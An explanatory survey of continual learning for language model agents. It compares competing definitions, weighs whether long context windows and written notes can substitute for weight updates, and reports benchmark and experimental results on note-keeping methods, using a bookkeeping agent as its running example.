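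Companies that regularly retrain from scratch avoid the loss of plasticity. Kumar and colleagues describe a price predictor that a company retrains every month on the previous twelve months of data. Each new network has all its plasticity, but the company loses the computation that went into the old one and anything that could be learned only from more than a year of data.

### Learning done by engineers

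A model that engineers retrain every month keeps changing, but it does little of the learning itself. This is the main complaint of Dupoux and colleagues, who write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" and that developers have "outsourced" learning to human experts. Engineers collect and clean the data, choose the order of training and decide when the result is good enough. If conditions change, they build a new model. A toddler with a new toy directs their own learning, choosing whether to try things at random, copy another child or follow an adult's instructions.

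Dupoux and colleagues think that larger training sets cannot solve the problem, because real life keeps changing and always produces cases that were not in the data. They propose an agent with three parts. System A learns by observing, for example by predicting what comes next. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. System M, the controller, uses signals such as surprise and uncertainty to select what to learn from and when to switch between observing, practising and going over old memories.

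In these terms, a language model's pre-training is one long period of System A, and its later training on human feedback is a separate period of System B. Engineers take the place of System M. A child who learns by imitation instead alternates between the two, watching someone else, trying the movement with their own, different body, and then watching again.

Dupoux and colleagues describe their proposal as a blueprint. They point to parts of it that already exist, such as agents that replay their most surprising experiences more often, but to no system that combines them. They would also keep System M fixed for the agent's whole life, as if evolution had set it. Sutton's design goes further by having every component learn continually, which Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists as the design's first special feature.

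Being autonomous is different from never ceasing to learn. A robot that learned a fixed maze without help and then stopped learning would be autonomous, but its problem would not be continual as Abel and colleagues define the term. A model that engineers retrained every night forever might be a continual learning agent without being autonomous.

Javed argued against synthetic data because he thinks it still depends on experts who can tell good data from bad. To see who is doing the work, he suggested asking what would happen if all the engineers at the AI companies went on vacation. Huang replied that some self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that engineers must have repeatedly corrected those simulations after comparing them with real roads. He wants agents to build their own simulators and correct them from experience.

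Engineers can justify doing the learning for a task that thousands of firms share, but rarely for one laboratory's slides. The bookkeeping agent that keeps notes does part of its own learning. It writes down the rule about the cleaning company without an engineer's help, but the bookkeeper noticed the mistake, and the harness's developer decided how the agent saves its notes and when it reads them.

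## Definitions used for language model agents

An accounting agent that writes its own notes is a poor fit for the older definition of continual learning. Hou and colleagues trace the mismatch to three assumptions that researchers in the older field shared but rarely stated:

- A system learns during a training stage, before anyone puts it to work.
- Its weights hold what it has learned.
- Gradient descent makes the changes, using data that someone supplied or collected beforehand.

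The bookkeeper's correction about the cleaning company doesn't fit any of the three assumptions. The agent receives it on the job and makes the change by writing a sentence in a file. Hou and colleagues regard the assumptions as design choices from the setting where the field developed, not as part of the goal.

Other work on language models drops the assumptions one at a time. Some systems adapt after deployment, though Hou and colleagues count this as learning only if the change persists. Generating twenty answers and picking the best may improve the result on that question, but it would not count by this definition because the model is unchanged afterwards. Some agents use feedback to revise their rules for dealing with people and tools, without changing their weights. Developers who still use gradient descent often train the model on its own attempts instead of on examples collected in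 advance, which tends to cause less forgetting. Other methods merge the weights of several models or rewrite a prompt until it works better.

Hou and colleagues therefore describe every method by when it learns, where it stores the result and how it makes the change. These can change over time. For example, the bookkeeper's rule starts in a note and moves into the weights if the firm later trains a model on it.

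This scheme sorts methods well, but it excludes almost nothing. It covers both a developer that continues pre-training on this year's news and an agent that saves one line of text. Deciding whether a particular agent learns continually requires a stricter definition.

### One rule for weights and notes

*Continual Learning Exam*, which presents a test for agents in professional work, gives a single formula that covers both kinds of learning:

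(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Here n counts updates, θₙ is the model's weights, and sₙ is whatever the agent retains outside them, such as notes and skill files. The experience eₙ can include records of work, training examples, rewards and corrections, and may come from many sessions. The update rule Uₙ computes new weights and new retained state from θₙ, sₙ and eₙ.

In the first month of the bookkeeping example, θ₀ is the model as the developer released it, s₀ is an empty notes file and e₀ is the record of the session, including the correction. The agent saves the rule, so s₁ contains it, while θ₁ is the same as θ₀. In month four, e₃ records that the firm has given up its warehouse, so a good update removes the rule. If the firm had its model retrained instead, the change would appear in θ.

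The methods from the older field fit the same formula. In replay, sₙ is the store of old examples. In elastic weight consolidation, it holds the estimates of how much each weight matters to earlier tasks. In both cases the retained state is there to help with updating the weights. For an agent with fixed weights it is the other way round, because θ never changes and everything the agent learns has to go into s:

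Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁).

The symbol θ covers only the language model's weights. Some agents keep a library of past cases and use a separate, learned procedure to choose which ones to show the model. That procedure may have trained weights of its own, but *Continual Learning Exam* counts them as part of s. An agent described as having "fixed weights" may therefore still contain parts that are trained.

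Several definitions treat the context window as a place where learning can happen, but the formula has no separate symbol for it, so it helps to add c for the text in the current window.

The formula alone rules out very little. An update that deletes every note or fills the notes with nonsense still satisfies it. Each definition of continual learning adds restrictions on which of θ, s and c may change, when, and what the changes must result in.

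### What each definition requires

Patel adopted the narrowest definition in June 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast: "the model's weights getting updated from deployment". In the notation above, θₙ₊₁ must differ from θₙ, so notes alone do not qualify. The experience must also come from work for users.

Taken literally, Patel's definition already applies to a product he discusses, the programming tool Cursor. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, and the model behind it handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. Deployment changes the model's weights, but in the same way for every user. Patel's definition doesn't require learning what is particular to one deployment, such as how an organisation fits together and what tends to go wrong there, but he says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this is the whole point of continual learning.

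The definition also leaves open how the update has to happen. A developer could collect successful sessions for a month and train its next release on them. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* grants that this might produce very powerful coding agents but rejects the idea that it amounts to continual learning. (Midtraining is a stage between pre-training and post-training.)

*Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, the opening post of a series on the forum LessWrong, defines a continual learner much more broadly, as an agent that "undergoes persistent updates during deployment". The update can be to the weights, the context window, the memory, the control code or the tools, so a lasting change in any of θ, s or c is enough. A coding agent that keeps an instruction file up to date already counts as an early form of continual learner.

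Because this bar is so low, *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* adds three measures of how effective a continual learner is. An agent is more effective to the extent that it

- undergoes persistent updates constantly,
- learns new and useful knowledge and capabilities efficiently through them, and
- does not catastrophically forget what it could already do.

Persistence is also a matter of degree here. An agent that did all six months of accounts in one very large context window would count as a continual learner, but a weaker one than an agent whose weights had changed permanently.

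Grading is sensible because agents differ in how well they learn, but the series gives no rule for weighing the three measures against each other. An agent that updates its notes after every invoice might learn much less than one that updates them once a month. Kumar and colleagues' objection to separate scores for forgetting and transfer applies here too. It is also unclear why frequent updates are good in themselves, since a firm that closes its accounts monthly loses nothing if its agent learns monthly.

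*Continual Learning Exam* adds a purpose to the definition. The agent uses feedback and records of its work to update its retained state, its weights or both, and the updates "aim to improve later task performance while preserving useful prior capabilities". A change that exists only in the context window does not count until the agent saves something from it.

The word "aim" makes this hard to apply. Nearly every memory feature aims to help, including those that don't. A stricter version would require results. Let P(θ, s) be an agent's average score on the tasks that come after update n. The agent has improved if

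P(θₙ, sₙ) > P(θ₀, s₀),

where the right-hand side is the score of a stateless control, the same agent with everything it has retained wiped before each task. It has kept its useful abilities if it also does no worse on earlier kinds of work that the firm still needs.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, divide continual learning into three levels according to what changes:

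1. In-context: the system takes in information over the course of a session and loses it at the end (c changes).
2. Storage-based: it writes to an external store that it can read in later sessions (s changes).
3. Parameter-based: its parameters change in response to experience (θ changes).

A system with none of these is frozen, so the probability that it gives a particular answer to a question is the same for every user and at any time. If two firms have each used a copy of an agent for six months and then ask the copies the same question about how to book a cleaning invoice, a consistent difference between the answers means that at least one copy has learned something.

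Pacchiardi and colleagues use "parameters" more broadly than most, to include how the models in a system are connected. An agent that rewrites its own architecture is therefore at their third level even if its language model has not changed. *Continual Learning Exam* would instead treat a change to the harness as a change in s.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also exclude cases where somebody has to decide to make the change, such as a user fine-tuning a model once or a developer releasing a new version. They are interested in systems that adapt to experience continuously and by themselves. Their definition does not require the system to get better. They want to know how to test such systems for safety, so the definition has to include a system that gradually becomes more willing to help with harmful requests.

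Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. This definition requires improvement but doesn't specify where it has to take place. No one can observe a system's whole existence in advance, so in practice a tester would have to check whether the agent was still improving late in the trial. An accounting agent might have most of what it can learn about one firm in its notes by the third month. If its scores then stay flat, it may have stopped learning, or it may have nothing left to learn about that firm. The new-client test described earlier would help distinguish these cases.

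### How much of the learning the agent directs

An agent can learn a great deal while people make all the decisions about how it learns. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks agents in five tiers by how much they decide about their own learning, and each tier includes the requirements of the tiers before it. The table illustrates the tiers with examples from accounting.

| Tier | What the agent does | In the accounting job |
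|---|---|---|
| T1 | Follows fixed rules about what to learn from, when to update and how to keep and reuse the result | The harness saves every correction at the end of the month |
| T2 | Makes these decisions itself within a given family of tasks, and checks and revises what it has learned | The agent picks the corrections worth saving and deletes the warehouse rule when the firm moves out |
| T3 | Does the same in unfamiliar fields, without a new procedure from people for each one | Moved to payroll, the agent works out what it should keep track of there |
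| T4 | Designs and checks its own investigation of a research problem that someone has set, and reuses the findings later | Asked why costs rise every winter, the agent plans and tests several explanations |
| T5 | Chooses its own research problems and changes its priorities as findings accumulate | The agent decides that late payments deserve a study |

According to *Continual Learning Exam*, current systems such as Claude Cowork and Codex use the fixed procedures of T1. Within these procedures, an agent can choose some of what it keeps, which is the beginning of T2.

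The step from T1 to T2 addresses part of Dupoux and colleagues' complaint that engineers do the learning on a model's behalf, but it does not guarantee that the agent learns more. An agent at T1 may improve more from good rules that a bookkeeper writes into a file than an agent at T2 does from saving the wrong rules itself.

T4 and T5 also require the ability to do research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested chose and ran their own experiments on an assigned question, which is a large part of T4, though they did it badly. They had no earlier projects to learn from. A future agent could become very good at such projects and still carry nothing over from one to the next. Since the tiers are cumulative, that agent would rank below a much less capable one that saves corrections by a fixed rule. The scale describes who controls the learning better than it measures how advanced an agent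 is.

### Related terms

In **online learning**, a system makes predictions, gets feedback and updates itself as the data arrive. It does not have to retain what it learned before. The small electricity-price predictor described earlier learns online, but it forgets each season's pattern as it learns the next, so it does not meet the definition in *Continual Learning Exam*, which requires a system to retain useful knowledge. An agent can also learn continually without learning online, for instance by working for a month and then updating its notes once from the whole record.

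In **test-time training**, a system constructs a training objective from the input it is working on and updates its weights, or a trainable memory, to meet that objective. If a model takes a few training steps on a long contract, answers questions about it, and then returns to its old weights, the weights have changed during deployment but the model keeps nothing from the contract for the next job. *Continual Learning Exam* says test-time training contributes to continual learning only when the useful changes carry over to later interactions.

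**Memory** differs from learning in that an agent can recall something without acting on it. An agent asked about the cleaning company may correctly reply that the bookkeeper wants a 60–40 split, but still charge the next invoice to the office budget. Memory tests often would not detect this. *Continual Learning Exam* gives the example of LoCoMo, which tests recall of earlier conversations but not whether the remembered information helps with a later task. Conversely, an agent that learned the split through retraining might apply it every time without being able to report that anyone ever corrected it.

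A saved file does not necessarily record something the agent has learned, either. The ledger persists from month to month and lets the agent carry on where it stopped, but being able to open it does not necessarily make the agent better at accounting.

**Sample efficiency**, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of data, causes more disagreement. In one online exchange about when AGI might arrive, a writer argued that it was far off because models learn so slowly and inefficiently. A reader replied that continual learning surely meant adapting in real time from very little data. The writer cited textbook definitions, which describe continual learning as training on one task after another while keeping the ability to do earlier ones. He pointed out that a system could do that and still be as inefficient as today's models.

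The older, formal definition of continual learning requires low loss on all the tasks so far, but sets no limit on the number of examples the network may use for each. Many people now hope that agents will learn from few examples. The definition in *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* accommodates both, since under it efficiency affects how effective a continual learner is, not whether it is one.

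A system can have either property without the other. A model that learns in context from three coded invoices is very efficient but keeps nothing after the session. If an agent needs 2,000 corrected invoices to learn a supplier's rule and then never forgets it, learning the rule will take more than forty years when the supplier bills four times a month.

The second agent shows why Patel, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, calls sample efficiency and continual learning "deeply connected problems". One job produces little data, so a learner that needs a lot of data can only learn what many jobs have in common, as Cursor's Tab model does. The two ideas are separate, but an agent needs both to learn one firm's habits.

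**Recursive self-improvement** means making lasting changes that improve the process of improvement itself. In the formula, new retained state sₙ₊₁ changes how the next update rule Uₙ₊₁ works. An agent that adds one budget rule to its notes every month, always in the same way, accumulates knowledge without improving how it learns. If it also added a note to check each new rule against the last three months of postings before saving it, and this made its later rules more accurate, that would be a small step toward recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement could also happen without a deployed agent that learns from its work. For example, a model with fixed weights might help a developer design a better training method, which then produces a model that is even better at designing training methods.

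### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions give different answers to three questions.

| Definition | Must the agent improve? | Must it keep earlier abilities? | Must the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* | No, but this makes it more effective | No, but this makes it more effective | No |
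| *Continual Learning Exam* | The updates must aim at it | The updates must aim at it, for useful abilities | No |
| Pacchiardi and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Lampinen, *What are the real problems of continual learning?* | Yes | This is one part of continual learning | No |

The definitions disagree about whether continual learning has to improve the agent. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes from the bookkeeper's correction that it must split every supplier's invoices 60–40, and saves this as a rule. Pacchiardi and colleagues and *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* would count this as continual learning, because the agent has undergone a persistent update and its behaviour has changed. Lampinen's definition would not. The disagreement comes largely from people using the term for different purposes. Someone who tests a system's safety needs to include changes for the worse.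 Pacchiardi and colleagues, for example, describe a hypothetical medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and loses its ability to reason about patients' privacy. A definition that includes such changes is of little use to someone who wants to know whether agents are catching up with experienced employees.

The older definition centred on retention, a requirement that newer ones relax. *Continual Learning Exam* requires an agent to keep only "useful" abilities, so it can forget the warehouse rule once the firm has left the warehouse. A conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) argues that retention is not enough, because a system must also revise its beliefs when new evidence arrives. Kumar and colleagues do not consider it catastrophic for an agent to forget information that never comes up again. Complete retention would be odd to require, since people get rusty at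 skills they don't use and are still considered able to learn. It is more reasonable to require an agent to keep its general abilities and whatever its current job needs.

A definition that requires only persistence rules out forgetting what was learned in a session, but it allows retraining to damage older skills. When the harness clears the context window, the agent loses the bookkeeper's correction but keeps all its original abilities. When retraining damages an old skill, the agent becomes worse at something than it was on its first day, which could affect work that had never given any trouble.

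Patel's definition is the only one in the table that requires weight updates, though others also use the term this way. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and longer context windows will make prosaic "continual learning" quite useful over 2026 and 2027, and puts the term in quotation marks when it refers to these substitutes. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* counts notes as continual learning but says there is a strong case that some parts of effective continual learning will need weight updates, because language models handle many interrelated ideas poorly in the context window.

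Patel may well be right that notes cannot build skills, but experiments could show this to be wrong, so it is better treated as a prediction than as part of the definition of continual learning. If the definition required weight changes, an agent that learned an entire job through its notes would not count as learning continually, and no experiment with notes could test whether agents can do so.

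The distinction between weights and everything else may not last, either. Lampinen points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that animals have no hard boundary between learning in the moment and learning for life. Connections between their brain cells change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, and he thinks AI systems may need a similar overlap to learn cumulatively. Patel himself says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models need an intermediate way of storing what they learn, because the working memory a model builds up in context takes too much space to keep growing. If developers build such a store, it may be hard to say whether changing it counts as changing the weights.

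## Whether long context and written notes are enough

An agent with fixed weights has to learn a job mostly from text, either a full record of its work in a very long context window or a shorter set of notes. Critics doubt that text can do for the agent what months of practice do for a person.

### The case that text is enough

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks text may be enough. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him when an AI would match a video editor who had spent six months learning what Patel and his audience like. Amodei replied that the AI would read Patel's earlier interviews, the history of his edits and what people wrote online in response, ask Patel and his staff questions, and do the job from that. He guessed, at about even odds, that this was one to three years away.

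Amodei argued that models leave training with much broader knowledge than any employee, so they have less to learn on the job. They also learn in context, which he compared to human learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". A person would need days or weeks to read the million tokens that a model can take in at once. Amodei said that broad knowledge and in-context learning "may just be enough", though he did not know for sure. Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job, and he saw a good chance of solving that within a year or two.

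Amodei's main evidence was programming, where he said users of Claude Code rarely complain that the model lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel answered that programming is a special case, because the code itself is a written memory of the project. Amodei took this as support for his view. If a model can read the code and pick up what a new engineer needs six months to learn, the context window has replaced those six months of learning. Both can be right, because text is enough when a job leaves nearly everything that matters in writing, and few jobs do so as fully as programming.

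Six months of work in most office jobs would not fit in a current context window. An employee who reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day would go through 3.75 million in 125 working days, several times what most models can take in. The accounting agent has only one session a month, so at 150,000 tokens per session, all six would fit in a window of a million. Patel pointed out that windows grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range for about two years. Amodei called this "an engineering and inference problem". Developers have to train models on longer text and find the memory to run them, but he sees no scientific obstacle.

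Notes take up much less of the context window than the tasks they record. *When Memories Get Good* describes a hypothetical model with a million-token window that does ten tasks a day. Each task takes up about 500,000 tokens and produces 1,000 tokens of notes, so the notes fill the other half of the window after 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes, compresses them and gains perhaps another 50 days. The model could continue for much longer if its harness loaded only the relevant notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a way to cut the active context needed to about a tenth, by letting the model itself decide what to keep, delegate or discard. These calculations all assume that a short note can hold whatever was worth learning from a long task, which the critics deny.

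Models have also become better at finding things in long texts. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on OpenAI's "eight-needle" retrieval test with texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 per cent with texts of up to a million. Such a model will probably find the cleaning company's rule anywhere in its context window, but working out how fifty rules affect one another is harder than finding one.

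### The cost of long text

A model stores intermediate results for every token it processes in a key-value (KV) cache, so that it does not have to compute them again. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, points out that this cache grows in proportion to the text and soon takes up more memory than the model's weights. An agent with six months of records in its context window needs about six times as much cache as one with a single month, even if its task is to pay one invoice.

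Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people compress what they learn rather than piling up records, and that this helps them generalise. Very few people can recall a random table of numbers years later, while a model can recall anything in its context window. This is a good objection to keeping the whole record, but a weaker objection to keeping notes, because a note such as the rule about the cleaning company is compressed too.

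### Concepts that build on one another

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that text in a model's context cannot replace changes to its weights, however much text the model can hold. He thinks a longer context window keeps a model from losing information but does not let it build new knowledge, by which he means new ways of thinking about a subject. He writes that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a leading expert in some field.

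Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which a developer trains a model on text with everything related to linear algebra removed, then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books.

Byrnes's reason is that a model produces each token by running the text through a fixed number of layers, each of which can build only on the results of the layers before it. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If none of these concepts is in the weights, the model has to work out all of them in a single pass. It then adds one token and starts again with the same weights, so Byrnes thinks the textbook is as unintelligible to it as before. A student's brain, by contrast, changes as she reads, and after a few weeks the same page makes sense to her.

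A commenter replied that the model could write its own explanation of a matrix, and later passes could read that explanation as a finished idea. The chain of concepts would then extend over many passes instead of fitting into one. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning might teach models to write explanations that suit them, but agreed that current models would fail the test. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that a model's notes only make the textbook longer.

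According to Byrnes, nobody has run the experiment, so his claim is still a prediction. It matters more for jobs that involve many new concepts that build on one another. Byrnes himself says that a person who had read as much code as a language model is trained on could do eight-hour programming tasks just by combining things they already knew. Bookkeeping is similar, because a firm's rules only combine concepts that training already covers, such as suppliers, budgets and percentages. The objection is much more serious for an agent that is supposed to develop a new field of science.

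Some lessons are also useful only once they have become automatic. A programmer who meets a new kind of bug has to reason it out. The second time, she remembers the first, and by the tenth she goes straight to the cause. An agent that relies on notes stays at the second stage, because each time it has to recognise that a note applies and then follow it. This is manageable for one rule about one supplier, but a video editor may apply dozens of small preferences to choose a single cut, and would be very slow if they had to look each one up.

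### Learning an unfamiliar game

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an agent can learn within a session. It puts agents in unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan their actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness that uses OpenAI's way of managing context.

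The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent comes mainly from better models, since both scores are for the standard harness. That harness lets a model carry forward any notes it keeps during a game, so part of the improvement may be in note-taking. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. This counts somewhat against Byrnes's view, because the model's own writing helped it think about something new. However, the rules of a small game form a much shorter chain of ideas than linear algebra does.

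The weights were the same, so the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent comes from the harness. OpenAI's version preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations. The gap therefore gives a rough idea of how much Astra lost when it had to rely on the notes it chose to keep. The run that preserved its reasoning also cost less ($19,000 instead of $26,000), perhaps because the model did not have to work out the same things twice.

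OpenAI had seen the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the model's difficulty in learning over time partly to a harness that discarded its reasoning and cut off older parts of the conversation.

The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role, since Astra had reached 62.7 per cent without it. But a harness may matter even more for other models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached that score with Strands' own harness, compared with the model's existing score of 30.16 per cent. The Strands harness has basic tools for searching and editing files. The comparison is fair only if both runs used the same games. If they did, the lower score reflects what that run's harness let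 the model remember more than what the model could learn.

These results show that a model with fixed weights can quickly learn something new within a session. A job is harder to learn than a game that responds immediately to every move. The standard harness also keeps notes only within each game, so the scores do not show whether an agent gets better at later games because of what it learned in earlier ones.

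### Three ways of keeping notes

In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can carry lessons from one kind of work to another without changes to their weights. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and worked through tasks in blocks of 50. After each task they found out only whether they had succeeded, and nobody told them when the kind of task changed.

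The tasks came from three benchmarks, which cover questions about databases, requests that an agent handles by calling software tools, and simulated science experiments. The researchers arranged them into four streams:

- In the **topic** stream, the agent answers questions about a Formula 1 database, then one from a programming community, then a medical one.
- In the **workflow** stream, it handles tool requests that leave out a necessary detail, then requests that are complete.
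- In the **domain** stream, it does science experiments, then complete tool requests, then Formula 1 questions.
- In the **compound** stream, it answers programming-community questions, then Formula 1 questions, and then handles incomplete and complete tool requests.

They compared three methods. ReasoningBank writes a short lesson after each task and stores it. For each new task, it retrieves the lesson from the most similar earlier task. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before every task. Meta-Harness uses a coding agent to edit the prompt, notes, skill files and control code, and keeps an edit only if it improves results on tasks from the current block.

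After each block, the researchers froze the harness and tested it on 50 new tasks of each kind (90 for the science experiments), with eight attempts per task. They compared its scores with those of the original harness, which had retained nothing and served as the stateless control.

Plasticity, P, is the average gain on each kind of task at the end of its own block. Stability, S, measures the damage that training on other kinds of task does:

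P = (1/K) Σ [A(τₖ, k) − Bₖ]

S = −(1/K) Σ (Iₖ + Fₖ)

K is the number of kinds of task, A(τₖ, k) is the score on kind k at the end of its block, and Bₖ is the control's score. Interference, Iₖ, is how far the score on kind k falls, on average, below the control's score before that kind's block begins. Forgetting, Fₖ, is how far the score falls between the end of that block and the end of the stream. Neither can be negative, so the best possible stability is zero.

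GEPA's results on the workflow stream are an example. On incomplete requests, the control scored 53.8 per cent, while GEPA reached 69.3 after the first block and fell to 56.3 after the second. On complete requests, GEPA rose from 77.3 to 83.8, with no interference beforehand. Plasticity is therefore (15.5 + 6.5) / 2 = 11.0, and stability is −13.0 / 2 = −6.5.

The table gives results in percentage points. The final gain is the average across all task types at the end of the stream.

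| | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final gain, topic | 0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Final gain, workflow | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Final gain, domain | 2.6 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Final gain, compound | 2.8 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| **Average final gain** | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Average plasticity | 3.3 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Average stability | −1.9 | −4.3 | −2.1 |

The gains are modest compared with the control's average score of 62 per cent. Most scores are based on 400 attempts, so chance could move each by about two points. The small losses on the topic stream are therefore weak evidence of harm.

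Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods trade stability for plasticity. GEPA fits this conclusion, since it learned the most and forgot the most. Meta-Harness does not, because it learned less than ReasoningBank on average and was also slightly less stable. Part of the pattern also comes from the measure itself, since an agent that has learned more has more to forget.

The agents' prompts show how the damage happened. After two blocks of database questions in the compound stream, GEPA's prompt included advice to explore the database and test queries. The agent received this advice on every task, and its score on incomplete tool requests fell 6.8 points below the control before it had trained on any. When those requests arrived, GEPA condensed seven sections on databases, totaling 3,386 characters, into one of 1,034 characters. By the end of the stream, its 4-point gain on Formula 1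 questions had disappeared. In the domain stream, GEPA happened to add new sections and keep the old ones word for word, and it forgot nothing about the science experiments.

Mixing old and new tasks protects neural networks from forgetting, but it reduced GEPA's final gain. When the researchers presented the four kinds of task from the compound stream in random order, the gain fell from 5.8 to 0.9 points because rules for all four had to share the limited space in a single prompt.

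### A habit carried into the wrong work

The workflow stream produced the clearest failure. In its first block, each request lacks a detail that the agent should ask the user for. Before training, the agent asked in only about 5 per cent of attempts and nearly always guessed instead. In the second block, the requests are complete and the scoring penalises needless questions.

GEPA taught the agent to ask for missing details, which it did in 29.8 per cent of attempts at incomplete requests. After the second block, it asked in 11.2 per cent, and most of its gain on these requests was gone. Meta-Harness showed a similar loss in the compound stream. It wrote a rule against guessing missing details into its prompt, notes and skill files, and the agent asked in 60.8 per cent of attempts. During the next block, an edit replaced the text in all three places with instructions to run the tools immediately,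 and the figure fell to 8.5 per cent.

ReasoningBank kept all its lessons but often retrieved the wrong ones. Complete and incomplete requests mention the same tools in almost the same words, so a request was about as similar to its closest match of the other kind as to its closest match of its own kind. By the end of the stream, ReasoningBank was retrieving a lesson from a complete request for 52 per cent of the incomplete ones, and its score on incomplete requests had dropped by 8 points.

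Yet a single note can cover both kinds of work by telling the agent to ask when a necessary detail is missing and otherwise go ahead. Meta-Harness wrote a rule with the right condition, then overwrote it. The failure is therefore better evidence of a problem with how these methods revise their notes than of a limit on what a note can express.

The accounting agent could easily go wrong in the same way. Suppose many invoices arrive in spring without a budget code. The agent guesses, the bookkeeper corrects it, and it makes a note to ask before posting an invoice. By summer, the firm has persuaded its suppliers to include the code, and the bookkeeper complains about unnecessary questions. The agent changes its note to "post invoices without asking". In autumn, a supplier forgets the code, and the agent guesses again. Looking up the most similar past invoice might not help, because an invoice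 with a code looks almost the same as one without.

A bookkeeper can prevent much of this by giving a reason with each correction. The agents in the experiment never received reasons. The harness could also test each new note on a few old invoices before saving it. The check in Meta-Harness used only tasks from the current block, so it could not detect when an edit had destroyed an older rule.

### Compressed memories

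Some researchers are trying an approach between keeping information as text and training it into the model's weights. In 2025, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Cartridges, which are small, trained substitutes for the KV cache of a long document or set of documents. To make one, the model first generates practice conversations about the documents. Training then adjusts the numbers in the Cartridge, but not the model's weights, until the model predicts nearly the same text with the Cartridge as it would with the full documents in its window. The harness can then load the Cartridge instead of the documents.

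A Cartridge made from last year's ledger and emails would take up much less memory than the originals and might preserve details that a written summary would leave out. But like trained add-on weights, it would be harder for the bookkeeper to correct than a note.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares Cartridges with seven other methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With Cartridges, the model forgot little but also learned little. Its performance mostly stayed flat or declined when it was given three unrelated kinds of task in a row. It also scored 0.8 points lower than the untouched model on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, though it retained its knowledge of unchanged facts well.

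The test put Cartridges at a disadvantage in two ways. The researchers made a new one at every stage, which left little chance for lessons to build up. They also made the Cartridges from whole articles, whereas the methods that train the weights used the changed facts directly, as questions and answers. Even so, a Cartridge is designed to stand in for a text, so there is little reason to expect it to teach a model more than the text would.

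### Which lessons notes can carry

Notes work well for facts and procedures. In the Wikipedia test, GEPA's prompt did better on the changed facts than any other method, although the model's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 out of 1. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also reports a test in a simulated Gmail account, where each step depends on the one before. A written playbook drawn from earlier attempts raised a larger model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent.

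Notes worked poorly when the lesson was a weak pattern spread over many cases. The researchers gave companies' annual reports to the small model, one year at a time, and had it predict whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A single report reveals almost nothing about which way the price will move. GEPA produced generic advice on financial analysis, and a playbook that fitted past years failed on later ones, while one method that trained the weights reached about 62 per cent accuracy on later years. A stronger model might write better notes, but a pattern that no single case shows clearly is hard to state in a sentence.

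Notes therefore work best for knowledge that an experienced worker could explain to a new colleague, including when it applies. For matters of taste, an agent can sometimes keep examples instead of rules, such as the paragraphs that Patel rewrote, but examples take up more room and the agent has to choose the right ones to load. Neither rules nor examples are likely to be enough for skills that must become automatic, or for a subject whose basic concepts are all new to the model.

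An agent can also use both text and weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* describes a training method in which the context stores lessons specific to a task, while the weights change more slowly and preserve general reasoning. On reasoning tasks, the method was up to three times as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning on the weights alone. In the accounting job, the 60–40 split would stay in a file that the bookkeeper can edit, and the weights would be trained on skills that the agent needs every month.

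## Whether a deployed model's weights can learn from its work

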